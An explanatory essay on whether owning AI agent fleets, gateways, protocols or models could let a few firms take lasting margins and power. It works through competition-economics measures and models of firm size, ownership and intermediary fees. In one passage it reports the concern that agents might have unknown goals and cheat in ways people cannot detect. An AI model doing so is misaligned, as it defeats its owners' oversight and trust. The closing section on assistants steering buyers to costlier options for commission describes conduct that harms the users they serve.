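# Control of AI agent fleets and the concentration of economic power: the case for and against

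## AI agents, their owners and the claim about power

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out tasks, including transactions, with little human direction. Firms and households use agents to compare prices, book travel, deal with suppliers and write code. When both sides of a deal use agents, the agents can settle the terms without a person reading them. One worry is that a small group could own most of the agents, or the points through which agents reach one another. That group could then keep a lasting share of the value traded and use the money to gain power over other people. A standing objection from competition economics is that high profits attract rivals, who push prices down.

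AI agents differ from ordinary chatbots in degree. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, says in its *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026) that a program becomes an agent when it does more than converse and can set goals, plan steps and operate external systems with almost no intervention by its user. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, applies four tests. A product had to do most of its work unsupervised, pursue a broad objective, be able to change things outside the conversation, and cope with loosely worded instructions. In practice, pursuing a broad objective meant making at least three tool calls by itself (requests from the model to another program, such as a search engine).

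An agent fleet is a large number of agents under one owner's control, often copies of one model. A retailer that runs five thousand copies of a purchasing agent has a fleet. So does a company whose assistant serves fifty million households. Each copy takes instructions from a different household, but the company can alter every copy with one update, which it could not do with employees. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that a firm can duplicate an improvement in data or algorithms across all its agents. The agent ecosystem is the wider set of agents, models, payment systems, marketplaces and protocols (shared message formats and rules) that let agents trade.

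### One purchase, from request to payment

In a machine-to-machine transaction, software acts for both sides. Suppose a woman tells the assistant on her phone to buy running shoes for under $100. The assistant passes her words to an AI model, which breaks the job into steps. The model's supplier can charge for each token in both the input and the output. A token is a fragment of text a few characters long. If the assistant's maker also owns the model, the charge stays within the company.

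The assistant then looks for shoes. It may query individual shops or a marketplace that lists many sellers. The marketplace can charge sellers a referral fee or sell them a higher ranking. A seller's agent returns sizes, stock, delivery dates and a price, and may be allowed to bargain. Few shops will build their own agent, so a software firm supplies it for a subscription or a fee per sale. The seller's agent also runs on a model, possibly the same one the buyer's assistant uses, in which case one supplier earns money from both agents.

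The last step is payment. OpenAI's developer guide, *Key concepts*, describes one way to pay without giving the assistant unrestricted use of a credit card. The assistant's operator prepares a one-time payment request with a maximum amount and an expiry date, and sends it to the payment firm the shop already uses. The payment firm returns a token, a code that stands in for the card. The operator forwards the token to the shop, which collects the money and ships the shoes as it would for any other order. The payment firm can take a processing fee. The assistant's operator can charge the shop for bringing the customer, charge the user a subscription, or sell advertising.

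Some invented figures show how the charges add up. Suppose the shoes cost $90. The marketplace takes 10 percent ($9.00), the payment firm 3 percent ($2.70) and the assistant 2 percent ($1.80), while the models and the seller's agent together cost another 50 cents. The seller is left with $76. An intermediary's take rate is the share of the transaction's value that it keeps, and the combined take rate here is $14 out of $90, or nearly 16 percent.

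Existing systems still carry out only part of this sequence. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) announced Instant Checkout, a service in which shoppers confirmed each step and merchants paid what the company called a small fee on completed purchases. By March 2026 OpenAI was letting merchants use their own checkouts and concentrating on helping users find products, according to Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms* (2026). In France, the Autorité found in July 2026 that agents still sent users to the shop's website to pay. Two months later the e-commerce company Shopify opened the checkouts of all its eligible merchants to agents that operate a web browser, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Opens Store Checkouts to AI Agents* (2026). These agents use pages designed for people and don't deal with a seller's agent.

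### What it means to control agents

"Control" of agents can refer to four positions, and different companies may hold them.

A model's owner decides who may use it, in which version and at what price. Most firms that sell agents do not own the model their agents run on. A firm can train its own model, rent another firm's and pay by use, or install an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Autorité considers renting the option that leaves a firm most dependent on its supplier. Nearly all of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so counting brands overstates the number of model owners.

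Whoever runs a fleet of AI agents decides what the agents pursue, how many work at once and which suppliers they try first. A wholesaler with ten thousand bargaining agents on a rented model runs the fleet but does not own the model. If the model's owner cuts off access, the wholesaler has to move its instructions and data to another model, and it is uncertain how well the agents will perform there.

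A gateway is a point that trade must pass through, such as a default assistant, a payment system or an app store. Its owner needs no agents of its own. Online shops are gateways to their own products, and they treat outside agents differently. Amazon blocks them, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), while Shopify has let them in. Older disputes over access to platforms concerned app makers, merchants and other businesses that wanted to come in, whereas an agent may enter an account as the representative of the customer who holds it. *Delegation Rights* (2026) therefore asks whether customers may choose how they use their own accounts, and observes that a blanket ban on agents may also protect the platform from new intermediaries on the user's side.

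Whoever sets the protocol writes the rules by which agents and shops exchange messages, and those rules can decide who takes part. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI developed with the payment company Stripe, a merchant applies to join and then submits its catalogue in regular data feeds. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google launched with a coalition of retailers and payment firms, a merchant publishes a file on its own website that lists what it offers. Both protocols are open source. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue in *Going Headless?* that anyone may connect through an open protocol, but this may not protect a supplier's economic position, because the company that owns the screen where the user types a request can still rank the supplier lower or replace the supplier's product with its own.

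Google has a presence in all four positions, since it owns the Gemini models, operates the Gemini assistant, builds that assistant into Android and launched a commerce protocol. A shop that rents a single sales agent controls little more than access to its own products.

The phrase "a small holder" is ambiguous too. It can mean a few people who own a great deal, such as five founders whose companies run 80 percent of all agents. It can also mean a firm that has a small share of all agents but that others cannot avoid dealing with. A payment company, for example, might run no agents and still collect a fee on every purchase that agents make. Breaking up fleets would reduce the founders' power but not the payment company's, while requiring assistants to accept several payment systems would do the opposite.

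### Terms and measures from competition economics

A margin is the difference between what a seller or intermediary is paid and what it costs to serve the customer. A café that makes a coffee for $3 and sells it for $4 has a margin of $1. Margin differs from take rate because it subtracts the firm's costs. The payment firm in the shoe purchase took $2.70, but if fraud losses and bank charges came to $2.50, its margin was 20 cents.

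Market power is a firm's ability to keep its price above cost for a long time without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. The only petrol station on a hundred kilometres of desert road has market power. Concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for most of a market's sales or users. A town's grocery market is highly concentrated if two supermarkets sell nearly all the groceries. Entry is the arrival of new competitors, or the credible threat of it. A baker may keep bread cheap because a second baker could rent the empty shop across the street.

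A switching cost is what a user loses in money, time, data or function by moving to a rival. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a woman who stays with her tax preparer because she would have to explain her finances again to a new one. Multi-homing means using several competing suppliers at once, as a household does when it subscribes to two streaming services. A user who already multi-homes loses almost nothing by switching.

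Economists have a simple measure for market power and another for concentration. The Lerner index, which the economist Abba Lerner proposed in 1934, expresses the margin as a fraction of the price:

L = (price − cost) / price

Cost here means marginal cost, the cost of serving one more customer, and the index is zero when price equals marginal cost. A booking agent that charges $5 for a booking that costs $4 to make has an index of (5 − 4) / 5 = 0.2. If better software cuts the cost to $1 and the price stays at $5, the index rises to 0.8. If rivals then force the price down to $1.25, the index returns to 0.2. Customers now pay $3.75 less than at the start, more than the $3 the software saved, and the margin on each booking has fallen from $1 to 25 cents.

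When a firm sets its most profitable price, the index, L, equals one divided by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage of sales the firm would lose by raising its price 1 percent. L is 0.2 for a firm that would lose 5 percent of its sales and 0.5 for one that would lose 2 percent. Anything that makes it easier for customers to leave raises the elasticity and lowers the index.

A firm with a high Lerner index can still lose money, and a software firm can lose a lot. Suppose the booking company sells 100 million bookings a year at $5 each, with a marginal cost of $1. Its Lerner index is 0.8, and it earns $400 million a year above marginal cost. If it also spends $1 billion a year developing its model, it loses $600 million.

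The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration as the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in percent. Squaring gives large firms more weight than their share alone would. If four firms have 25 percent each, the index is 4 × 25² = 2,500. If one of the four has 70 percent and the others have 10 percent each, it is 4,900 + 300 = 5,200. A single firm with the whole market gives 10,000.

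The concentration index depends on what one counts. Imagine ten companies that each run a tenth of all shopping agents, and one payment system that all ten have to use. The index is 10 × 10² = 1,000 for agents and 100² = 10,000 for payments. A study of fleets alone would miss the payment company, which runs no agents but holds a position that none of the ten can avoid.

### The claim as a chain of five links

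The worry about agents and power joins several predictions together. Each of them has its own answer from competition economics.

1. A few owners come to control much of the agent activity in the economy. The economist replies that a big share may only reflect a better or cheaper product, and that, as Hadfield and Koh put it, "large firms need not imply market power".
2. Those owners can charge above cost. The reply is that customers who can move to another agent with little trouble will do so when the price rises, which is why Rothschild and colleagues think agents could set off fierce competition among intermediaries.
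3. The margin lasts. The reply is that a lasting margin is visible to investors, who will pay for entry unless something specific keeps new firms out.
4. The margin compounds into wealth for the owners. The reply is that firms often spend the expected gains in advance, on the race to win the position, and that taxes and outside shareholders take part of whatever remains.
5. Wealth becomes power over others. The reply is that money buys influence only as far as law and institutions allow, and that rival interests with money of their own push the other way.

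The argument in this form needs all five predictions to hold, so a critic can defeat it by refuting any one of them. It is also less likely to be right than any single prediction. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, the chance of all five holding would be about 33 percent (0.8^5).

Control can also give owners power more directly, by letting them refuse service. The owner of a gateway might charge nothing and still be able to shut out a seller, a newspaper or a political party that depends on it. Similarly, the owner of the petrol station on the desert road has power over a stranded driver, whether or not the station overcharges, because the owner can refuse to serve them. Evidence that margins on agent trade are thin would count heavily against the second, third and fourth links, but it would not rule out this kind of power.

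## Theory: why owners of agents might grow very large

The claim that AI agents could concentrate economic power assumes that a few owners will come to run much of the economy's agent activity. Firms have long had a reason to grow. Hadfield and Koh quote the economist Frank Knight, who wrote in 1933 that the chance of monopoly profit offers "a powerful incentive to continuous and unlimited expansion of the firm". Yet no market economy has merged into a single company. Chicago Booth's *Market economies are becoming top heavier* recounts that Ronald Coase, as a student in the 1930s, puzzled over why Western countries had both firms and markets, but not just one firm. His answer, published in 1937, was that coordination has a cost both within firms and in markets. A company makes something itself when that costs less than finding a supplier and agreeing terms, and it stops growing when one more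 task would be cheaper to buy in.

In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that coordinating an economy from the centre is hard because no planning board could ever be well enough informed. He was replying to the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who had argued that a well-informed board could run an economy by setting prices and production targets. Hayek wrote that much of what matters is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which truck will drive home half empty tonight. The people who hold this knowledge often cannot put it into words, and a report would be out of date by the time it reached the centre. Hayek was writing about governments, but the head office of a large company has the same difficulty with its branches.

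### Two managers and a headquarters

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) build a model of when AI would overturn Hayek's conclusion. Two managers each run a café, and a headquarters works with both. Either the headquarters owns both cafés (central ownership) or each manager owns one (local ownership).

Contracts in the model are incomplete, meaning nobody can foresee and write down everything that might matter. A contract cannot specify, for example, how hard a manager should work at learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Each party chooses how much effort to invest and bears the whole burden of it but later receives only part of the gain, so all three tend to invest too little. Ownership matters because it changes what each party could earn if cooperation broke down, and so how much of the gain each can expect.

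The model divides the gain according to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Each of the three parties receives the average amount it adds to output when they join one at a time, taken over all six possible orders. The managers cannot cooperate without the headquarters, so a manager who joins before it adds only what one person can produce alone. This happens in three of the six orders. In one order the manager joins after the headquarters but before the other manager, and in two the manager joins last. The three situations therefore get weights of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3.

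The technology has two parameters. The coordination multiplier, λ (lambda), is how many times more valuable an extra unit of effort becomes when the headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one. The local autonomy parameter, α (alpha), is the fraction, from 0 to 1, of the value of a manager's effort that the manager could obtain without the headquarters.

Suppose an extra hour of a manager's effort is worth $60 when that manager and the headquarters run one café together, and that α is 0.2, so that the hour is worth $12 to the manager alone. Under local ownership these two situations contribute (1/6 × $60) + (1/2 × $12) = $16 to the manager's reward for the hour. Under central ownership a manager alone has no café, and the $12 disappears. But the headquarters now brings both cafés to the partnership, so the hour there is worth λ × $60, which contributes λ × $10. The case in which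 all three work together pays the same under either form of ownership. Central ownership therefore gives the manager the stronger incentive when λ is above 1.6. In general the comparison is

λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α

Owning the cafés never weakens the headquarters' incentive to invest. Central ownership therefore produces a larger total surplus if λ exceeds 1 + 3α.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. With α at 0.2 and λ at only 1.3, central ownership could still be better if the headquarters' investment mattered much more than the managers'. The condition also concerns only efficiency. The model has no rival café chain or menu prices, so it cannot show whether a large owner could charge customers more than cost.

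Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give a practical reason for λ to be high. If ten cafés coordinate directly, each deals with nine others, which makes 90 links counted in both directions. If they coordinate through a headquarters, ten links are enough. The headquarters can also discipline a café by shutting it out of the whole network, whereas another café could withhold only its own cooperation.

Agents weaken this argument to the extent that they lower the cost of direct links. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Goldfarb observes that better coordination could just as well favour networks of small independent firms. Coase's reasoning leads to the same doubt. If agents halve both the cost of running a large company and the cost of dealing with outside suppliers, the balance between the two need not change.

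### Knowledge that can and cannot move

To include Hayek's point about local knowledge, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give each manager a second asset, knowledge without which the café is worth nothing. They first assume that managers cannot transfer this knowledge. A headquarters that owns both cafés and works with one manager can then run only that manager's café, because neither of them knows how to run the other café. The multiplier no longer applies, so in the example central ownership now contributes $10 to the manager's reward, while local ownership still contributes $16. The headquarters' own incentive is the same either way, so local ownership is better however large λ is.

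AI changes the result if it can turn local knowledge into something that can be copied. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways this happens. AI digitises written records, extracts know-how from recordings of skilled people at work, and finds patterns that no person could have listed. Their example is Walmart, whose analysts in Arkansas can learn from checkout data what only a shopkeeper once knew. The headquarters can then own both the knowledge and the café, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

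The owner of an agent fleet has an advantage because what an agent learns at work, such as which offers a supplier turned down, is digital from the start. The owner can copy it to every other agent unless a contract or law forbids it. Hayek's obstacle remains for whatever customers and workers know but do not tell the agent. In *Would AI enabled communism work*, an essay in the Khaleej Times, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu quotes Hayek's remark that such knowledge "cannot enter into statistics" and infers that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some knowledge will be hard for AI to capture, because models have few examples of rare situations to learn from and people with unusual tastes are hard to predict. They expect AI to capture more of it as it improves, but this is close to an assumption, since their chapter's premise is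 an AI that can do all human cognitive work.

Goldfarb raises a more damaging objection, that knowledge can also move outwards. A franchise company's headquarters has a great deal of unwritten skill in marketing and supply chains, while the local café's routines are already in the franchise manual. A café owner who could get the headquarters' skills from an AI model might leave the chain. In the theoretical model, AI would then raise α as well as λ. If α rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the threshold for λ would rise from 1.6 to 3.4.

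Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that this is possible, though they expect central ownership to win where cafés depend heavily on one another. The point is clearer in a simpler version of the model, which Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) presented at a workshop. It has one entrepreneur and one headquarters. Once knowledge can move, the better owner is whichever of them has the investment that adds more. Codifying knowledge removes Hayek's argument for local ownership, but we would need a separate argument to show that the headquarters should own everything.

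Goldfarb also expects small firms to get the same tools as large ones, as happened with personal computers and mobile phones. Small firms could still be at a disadvantage. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that if everyone can fully analyse the same public information, the profit from it goes to whoever has the capital to act on it. Two traders with equally good agents may spot the same bargain, but only the one with $50 million can buy it. This argument is reasoning about the future, and the paper acknowledges that whether large pools of capital earn better returns than small ones has been an open empirical question.

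### How much a headquarters can handle

Hayek's argument also had a part about capacity. Even if every fact reached the centre, no one mind could work through them all. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig represent this with N managers and a headquarters that can process only K of their cafés. If the managers are all alike, central ownership is better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With two managers and K = 2, this becomes 1 + 3α again. With ten managers and α = 0.2, the expression in brackets is about 1.24. A headquarters that can process two of the ten cafés then needs a multiplier above 5 × 1.24, or about 6.2. Few businesses can make effort six times as productive by coordinating it. The threshold falls to about 2.5 if the headquarters can process five cafés, and to about 1.24 if it can process all ten.

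This large fall depends partly on the model's strong assumption that a café the headquarters owns but cannot process adds nothing when its manager and the headquarters work together. If such a café kept its ordinary value and lost only the gain from coordination, the same algebra would give a threshold of about 2.2 for K = 2. More capacity would still favour central ownership, but much less strongly. The model also uses the same multiplier whether the headquarters coordinates two cafés or ten. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call this a strong simplification and suggest reading λ as a lower bound.

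AI raises K because a model can take in far more text at once than a person can, and can search a company's records as needed. *Organization Design for Complex Worlds* (2026) reaches a compatible result in a different model of limited attention. In one case, merging two divisions never increases the losses from poorly adapted decisions, and it can reduce them when the divisions' problems are related. The extra burden of dealing with a headquarters could still make separate divisions preferable. The paper cites McElheran (2014), which found that firms with several sites delegate information technology purchasing where local information matters more and centralise it where coordination matters more.

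Even a headquarters with unlimited capacity would face delay. Trading programs sit next to the stock exchange's computers because milliseconds matter, and a rover on Mars has to act by itself because a signal from Earth takes minutes to arrive. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list such cases among the reasons an economy run wholly by AI might stay partly decentralised. These are good reasons to let an agent decide on the spot, but weaker reasons for agents to have different owners. NASA owns its rovers however independently they drive, and one company can likewise own a whole fleet of agents and set their goals while leaving every decision to the individual copies.

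Incomplete contracts matter more directly to ownership. Machines are no better than people at listing every contingency in advance, and they create new ones by acting quickly and in large numbers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore think that separate AI agents may need control rights of their own for situations that no contract covers. As counterevidence, they cite tests from 2025 in which teams of agents often failed to beat one capable agent with good tools. A single agent can also take many jobs at once, which researchers have begun to study in simulated markets.

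### Scale, scope and incentives

Hadfield and Koh consider the limits on firm size that economists have proposed since Coase and ask which of them come from human nature. People can share only so much information in a day, and most would rather not work, so firms pay for supervisors and bonuses. In principle, copies of a software agent have neither limitation. If agents can share information almost instantly and their designers can train them not to shirk, a company could add its ten-thousandth agent without adding a layer of managers.

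Hadfield and Koh also note that designers cannot be sure what goals their agents have learned, and that agents might cheat in ways people cannot detect. A fleet owner may therefore save on bonuses but spend the money on testing and monitoring. Copies of an agent are also likely to share its faults. Ten thousand copies of one purchasing agent may all overpay the same supplier at once, while ten thousand human buyers would make different errors, many of which would cancel out.

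Hadfield and Koh's argument about scale is based on a feedback loop in which agents at work produce data, the owner uses the data to improve them, and better agents win more work. A fleet handling a million purchases a day would learn faster than one handling a thousand, and each lesson would reach every copy. Whether the lead keeps growing depends on how soon extra data stops helping. Earlier research on prediction found diminishing returns. After enough sales records, for example, more of them barely improve a forecast of demand. Hadfield and Koh think that learning to do a job may be different, and that agents may keep improving long after a human would have nothing left to learn. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites a model by Joshua Gans in which the firm that is behind can instead benefit more from new data, if returns fall quickly enough. No measurements on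 fleets of working agents have settled the question.

A firm's scope is the range of things it does. An agent trained to negotiate freight contracts might also be good at negotiating office leases, which would give its owner a reason to enter a second industry. Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023) model this kind of expansion in *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age*. In their model, firms hold scarce capabilities that make them competitive in various markets. They can merge to combine capabilities, split to separate them, or acquire ones that nobody yet holds. An industry is stable when no such move would be profitable.

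A freight broker and a letting agency gain little by merging while one depends on knowledge of ports and the other on knowledge of neighbourhoods. If good negotiating software becomes the main thing that wins business in both markets, one firm that owns it can serve both. Chen and colleagues find upper and lower bounds on the size of the largest firm, and these bounds jump abruptly as the capabilities valued in different markets overlap more. Hadfield and Koh read this as a sudden change from many specialised firms to a few that operate across many industries, and they expect AI to bring the change closer by making it cheaper for one firm to hold varied capabilities. The model was built to explain the internet conglomerates of the past twenty years, so applying it to AI agents is an extrapolation.

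Giustiziero, Kretschmer and colleagues observe in *Hyperspecialization and Hyperscaling* that digital firms tend to be very large but to carry out few stages of production themselves. A company whose software can serve another million customers at little cost loses money by diverting its staff to run warehouses, so it buys that service from others. This pattern is compatible with a firm that sells one kind of agent to dozens of industries, but fits badly with one that also owns trucks and shops.

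The law hinders some of these combinations. Competition authorities can block a merger that would make a firm more efficient, and licensing rules keep pilots and doctors in charge of decisions that software might otherwise centralise. Privacy rules can prevent a company from pooling customers' data, though Korinek and Vipra warn that they can also protect the company that already holds the most data.

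### The cost of supplying models

Most firms that sell agents rent the underlying model, and the economics of supplying models could lead to concentration even if thousands of firms ran fleets. Korinek and Vipra divide a model's cost into three parts: a large fixed sum to train it, a smaller fixed sum to adapt it to a particular use, and a small amount for each answer it produces.

Suppose that training costs $1 billion a year and each task costs 1 cent to run. Because of economies of scale, a supplier that handles one billion tasks a year has an average cost of $1.01 per task, while one that handles 100 billion has an average cost of 2 cents. The owner also benefits from economies of scope, because the same model can plan holidays and check computer code, which spreads the training cost over many industries. The advantage is smaller for agents that work for hours on one task, because running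 costs then make up more of the total. Korinek and Vipra treat the amount of computation needed to replace an hour of human work as an open question.

Korinek and Vipra worry mainly about how fast the fixed cost of developing a model is rising. They cite an estimate that spending on computation for the most advanced models had roughly tripled each year. If customers' payments leave suppliers $10 billion a year above running costs, and a competitive model costs $2 billion a year to develop, the market can support five suppliers. If the development cost then triples to $6 billion and the market has not grown, it can support only one. Korinek and Vipra call this a growing force towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. But the market for AI has been growing too, and if the $10 billion also tripled, there would still be room for five suppliers. They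 say it is unclear whether the market or the development cost will grow faster.

A leading lab might also extend its lead by using its best model to develop the next one. Korinek and Vipra expect that lead to last only if further progress does not become harder too quickly. They consider network effects weaker for AI models than for social media, because one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins.

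The market that Korinek and Vipra observed in November 2024 was fiercely competitive. A year earlier, OpenAI's GPT-4 had been clearly ahead of every other model. Since then, 16 labs had overtaken its original version, and xAI had reached third place in a popular ranking within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI's cost of producing a given amount of text had fallen 92 percent in less than 20 months, and prices barely covered the suppliers' running costs. Korinek and Vipra do not take this as proof that competition will last, since several internet platforms went through years of crowded, loss-making competition before one or two survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

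Another worry is vertical integration, in which one company owns successive stages of supply. Google makes AI chips, trains models on them and puts the models into its email and document software. Integration can lower prices by removing one firm's markup on another's product. It can also let a company with market power in chips or office software extend that power to the market for agents, by denying rivals an essential input or a route to customers.

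### Evidence from retailing and other industries

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support their predictions with history, much of it from retail. In the 1980s the American biscuit chain Mrs. Fields Cookies installed a system at headquarters that told each store when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said the store manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make one. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and buyers there, rather than store managers, chose what each store stocked. As the model describes, both companies made local knowledge transferable and then moved decisions to the centre.

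Large retailers meanwhile took over much of the trade. Single-shop businesses accounted for about half of American retail sales and employment in 1977 and a third in 2007. The combined share of the four largest retailers rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to more than 40 percent. Across American private industry, the average share of the four largest firms has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest more in information technology have also grown, much more in sales than in number of employees.

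These figures fit the theory, but they are weak evidence about AI agents. The store systems automated stock control and baking schedules, and most of the growth in retail chains came before modern AI. Corporate concentration in the United States has been rising for about a century, so something besides AI must explain most of it. The link with technology spending does not show that the spending caused the growth either, since a company growing for other reasons can afford more computers. National shares can also mislead. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite a study by Smith and Ocampo, who attribute most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990 to chains expanding into new areas. When a chain opens in a town that had two local shops, its national share rises even though the town may now have three shops to choose from.

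Evidence on AI itself is thinner. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, reviews work by Babina and colleagues, who found in 2024 that firms investing in AI had higher sales and more new products, and that the growth was concentrated among firms that were already large. This evidence is closer to the claim, but it covers many kinds of AI and does not isolate fleets of agents. Goldfarb cites a field experiment at a large company in which individuals with AI did as well at developing new products as teams without it, which would help a small firm more than one that already has teams. He also cites Shopify and Amazon's marketplace, where millions of small sellers make their own business decisions with tools that only large companies once had, though all of these sellers depend on those two platforms.

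### Size and market power

A company can be very large without being able to overcharge. Suppose one firm runs 70 percent of all purchasing agents because a task costs its system $1.00, while three equal rivals need $1.10. That market is highly concentrated, but if customers can switch freely and the rivals can take on more work, the leader loses its customers if it charges much more than $1.10. Its Lerner index, the markup over marginal cost as a share of price, can therefore be at most about 0.09.

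However, growth can create market power as a by-product. Legros, Newman and Udvari (2023) study an industry of many identical producers who face incentive problems and can either stay independent or sell their assets to professional managers. Their model has no important economies of scale in production, yet it usually produces an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers. AI agents could weaken this mechanism by removing the incentive problems, and with them a motive for merging, or strengthen it by making large firms easier to manage.

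Hadfield and Koh leave the welfare effects of very large firms open. They caution that size need not bring market power, and that "market power need not imply consumer harm". A dominant firm whose agents cut the cost of handling an insurance claim from $40 to $10 might lower its price from $44 to $30. Its Lerner index would rise from 0.09 to 0.67, but its customers would pay $14 less.

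## Theory: how an owner can take a margin from trade between machines

To take a margin, an owner of AI agents needs some advantage over the people and firms that trade, because size alone is not enough. The owner might own a gateway, steer its users' purchases, run agents that bargain better or act faster, learn from other people's deals, supply the agents on both sides, or own a model that many firms depend on. Different people pay in each case, and different things can end the margin.

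### A fee at a gateway

Suppose machines make a billion purchases a day through one payment system, at ten cents each. A 2 percent fee on that $100 million of trade adds only a fifth of a cent to each purchase, but it brings in $2 million a day, or about $730 million a year. Payments this small are already technically possible. *Paying to Know* (2026) describes x402, a protocol that lets a server charge an agent less than one cent and receive payment in under a second. The agent pays in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar.

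If it costs 0.15 cents to process a purchase, the owner's margin is 0.05 cents, or about $180 million a year.

Fees build up when trade passes through several gateways. If an assistant, a marketplace, an identity service, a payment system and a delivery broker each take 2 percent of what reaches them, the seller receives 0.98^5, or 90.4 percent, of what the buyer paid, and the other 9.6 percent goes in fees. A seller whose margin was 10 percent of the price would have almost nothing left, and would have to charge more or stop selling there. The side that can more easily trade elsewhere pays less of the fees.

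A gateway's owner can also take money without announcing a fee. *Single-Item Auctions with a Monopolist Intermediary* (2026) analyses a platform that carries bids to a seller and can withhold some of them or insert its own. Suppose two agents bid $100 and $90 for an hour of computing time, and the seller charges the winner the second-highest bid, or a minimum of $60 if there is only one bid. The seller gets $90 if the platform passes on both bids. But the platform can hide the lower bid, give the seller $60, still charge the winner $90 and keep the $30 difference. A seller who suspects this can raise the minimum price, so the outcome may depend on whether the seller or the platform commits to its rules first.

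### Why position can matter more than size

The Shapley value, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model uses to divide the gain between café managers and their headquarters, also gives a rough idea of how much a gateway's owner can demand. Each party receives the average value it adds by joining, taken over every order in which the parties could join.

Suppose a buyer, a seller and one indispensable gateway can together create $90 of value. They create none of it until all three are present, so whoever arrives last gets credit for the whole $90. Each is last in a third of the possible orders of arrival, so each receives $30 on average.

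If a second gateway can do the job equally well, the four parties can arrive in 24 different orders. A gateway earns credit only when it arrives third, after the buyer and the seller but before its rival, which happens in two of the 24 orders. Each gateway therefore receives 2/24 of $90, or $7.50, and the buyer and the seller receive $37.50 each. With three gateways, each would get $3. Adding the second gateway cuts the first one's share by three quarters, even though the first is no smaller or worse at its job, because the others can now trade without it. A firm with twenty employees and no agents would receive $30 if it ran the only register in which agents can prove their identity, four times as much as a firm with a million agents and one equally capable rival.

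The Shapley value describes one reasonable way to split the gains and does not predict prices. If the two gateways quoted fees to the same customers, each could win all the trade by charging slightly less than the other. This competition would push their share towards zero and leave the buyer and the seller with about $45 each. *Structural holes in social networks* (Goyal and Vega-Redondo, 2005) builds such competition into its model, where an intermediary earns money only if it lies on every path between two traders, and then receives the same share as each of them. Two indispensable gateways in a row would each take a quarter of the $90, or $45 together.

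Goyal and Vega-Redondo then let the traders choose their own connections. They find that in a large group the only stable network, apart from one with no links, is a star, in which everyone connects to a single central trader. Traders at the edge want few intermediaries between them and everyone else, and the central trader gains from each new link. If ten identical traders form a star and every pair can create $90, the central trader earns $1,485 and each of the others $285, before the cost of links. If a trader can maintain only a few links, several smaller centres form instead. Software can handle far more connections than a person, so a single star is more plausible for agents than for people.

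Experiments with people partly support the idea that only indispensable intermediaries profit. Choi and colleagues found that in networks of up to ten people, intermediaries took most of the value only if at least one of them lay on every route. In *Trading in Complex Networks* (2019), Cardoso, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues repeated the experiment with 26 people and no indispensable positions. Each participant named a price for letting a good worth 100 tokens pass, and the good took the cheapest route, usually through six or seven people.

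Intermediaries still made large profits. The cheapest route cost 28 tokens on average in a randomly connected network and 77 in a "small-world" network. In the small-world network, trade broke down in almost a third of rounds because even the cheapest route cost more than 100. Participants seemed to raise their price after a round in which they had been on the winning route and lower it otherwise. In further simulations, prices were lower in networks with more routes that shared no intermediary. A gateway may thus be able to charge for some time even when trade could go around it, though nobody in the experiment could build a new route.

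*Delegation Rights* applies the Shapley value to a user, the provider of the user's agent and a platform on which the user has an account. When only all three together can create the $90, each receives $30. If the agent can instead work through an ordinary web browser without the platform's help, and this clumsier method creates $45, the platform's share falls to $15 and the other two receive $37.50 each. If the agent can't do that but the user can shop by hand on the platform and get $60 of value, the agent's provider receives only $10, while the user and the platform get $40 each. A platform with the right to block agents can therefore protect its share. The model also implies that users and agent providers will invest less in making agents work well on a platform that can shut them out later.

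### Steering, ranking and paid placement

The maker of an assistant that chooses on a user's behalf can earn money from the sellers the assistant chooses among. Suppose two hotels are equally good. One charges $100 a night and pays the maker a 5 percent commission, while the other charges $110 and pays 15 percent. The maker earns $5 from the first booking and $16.50 from the second, so it gains $11.50 by steering the guest to the room that costs $10 more. A single commission rate for all hotels would weaken this incentive but not remove it, because 5 percent of $110 is still more than 5 percent of $100.

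Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* asks how someone buying an airline ticket could know whether an AI agent found the best deal or charged more and took a cut. The institute, which campaigns against monopoly, wants agents that do the work of a human representative to have the same legal duty of loyalty as an estate agent or a lawyer.

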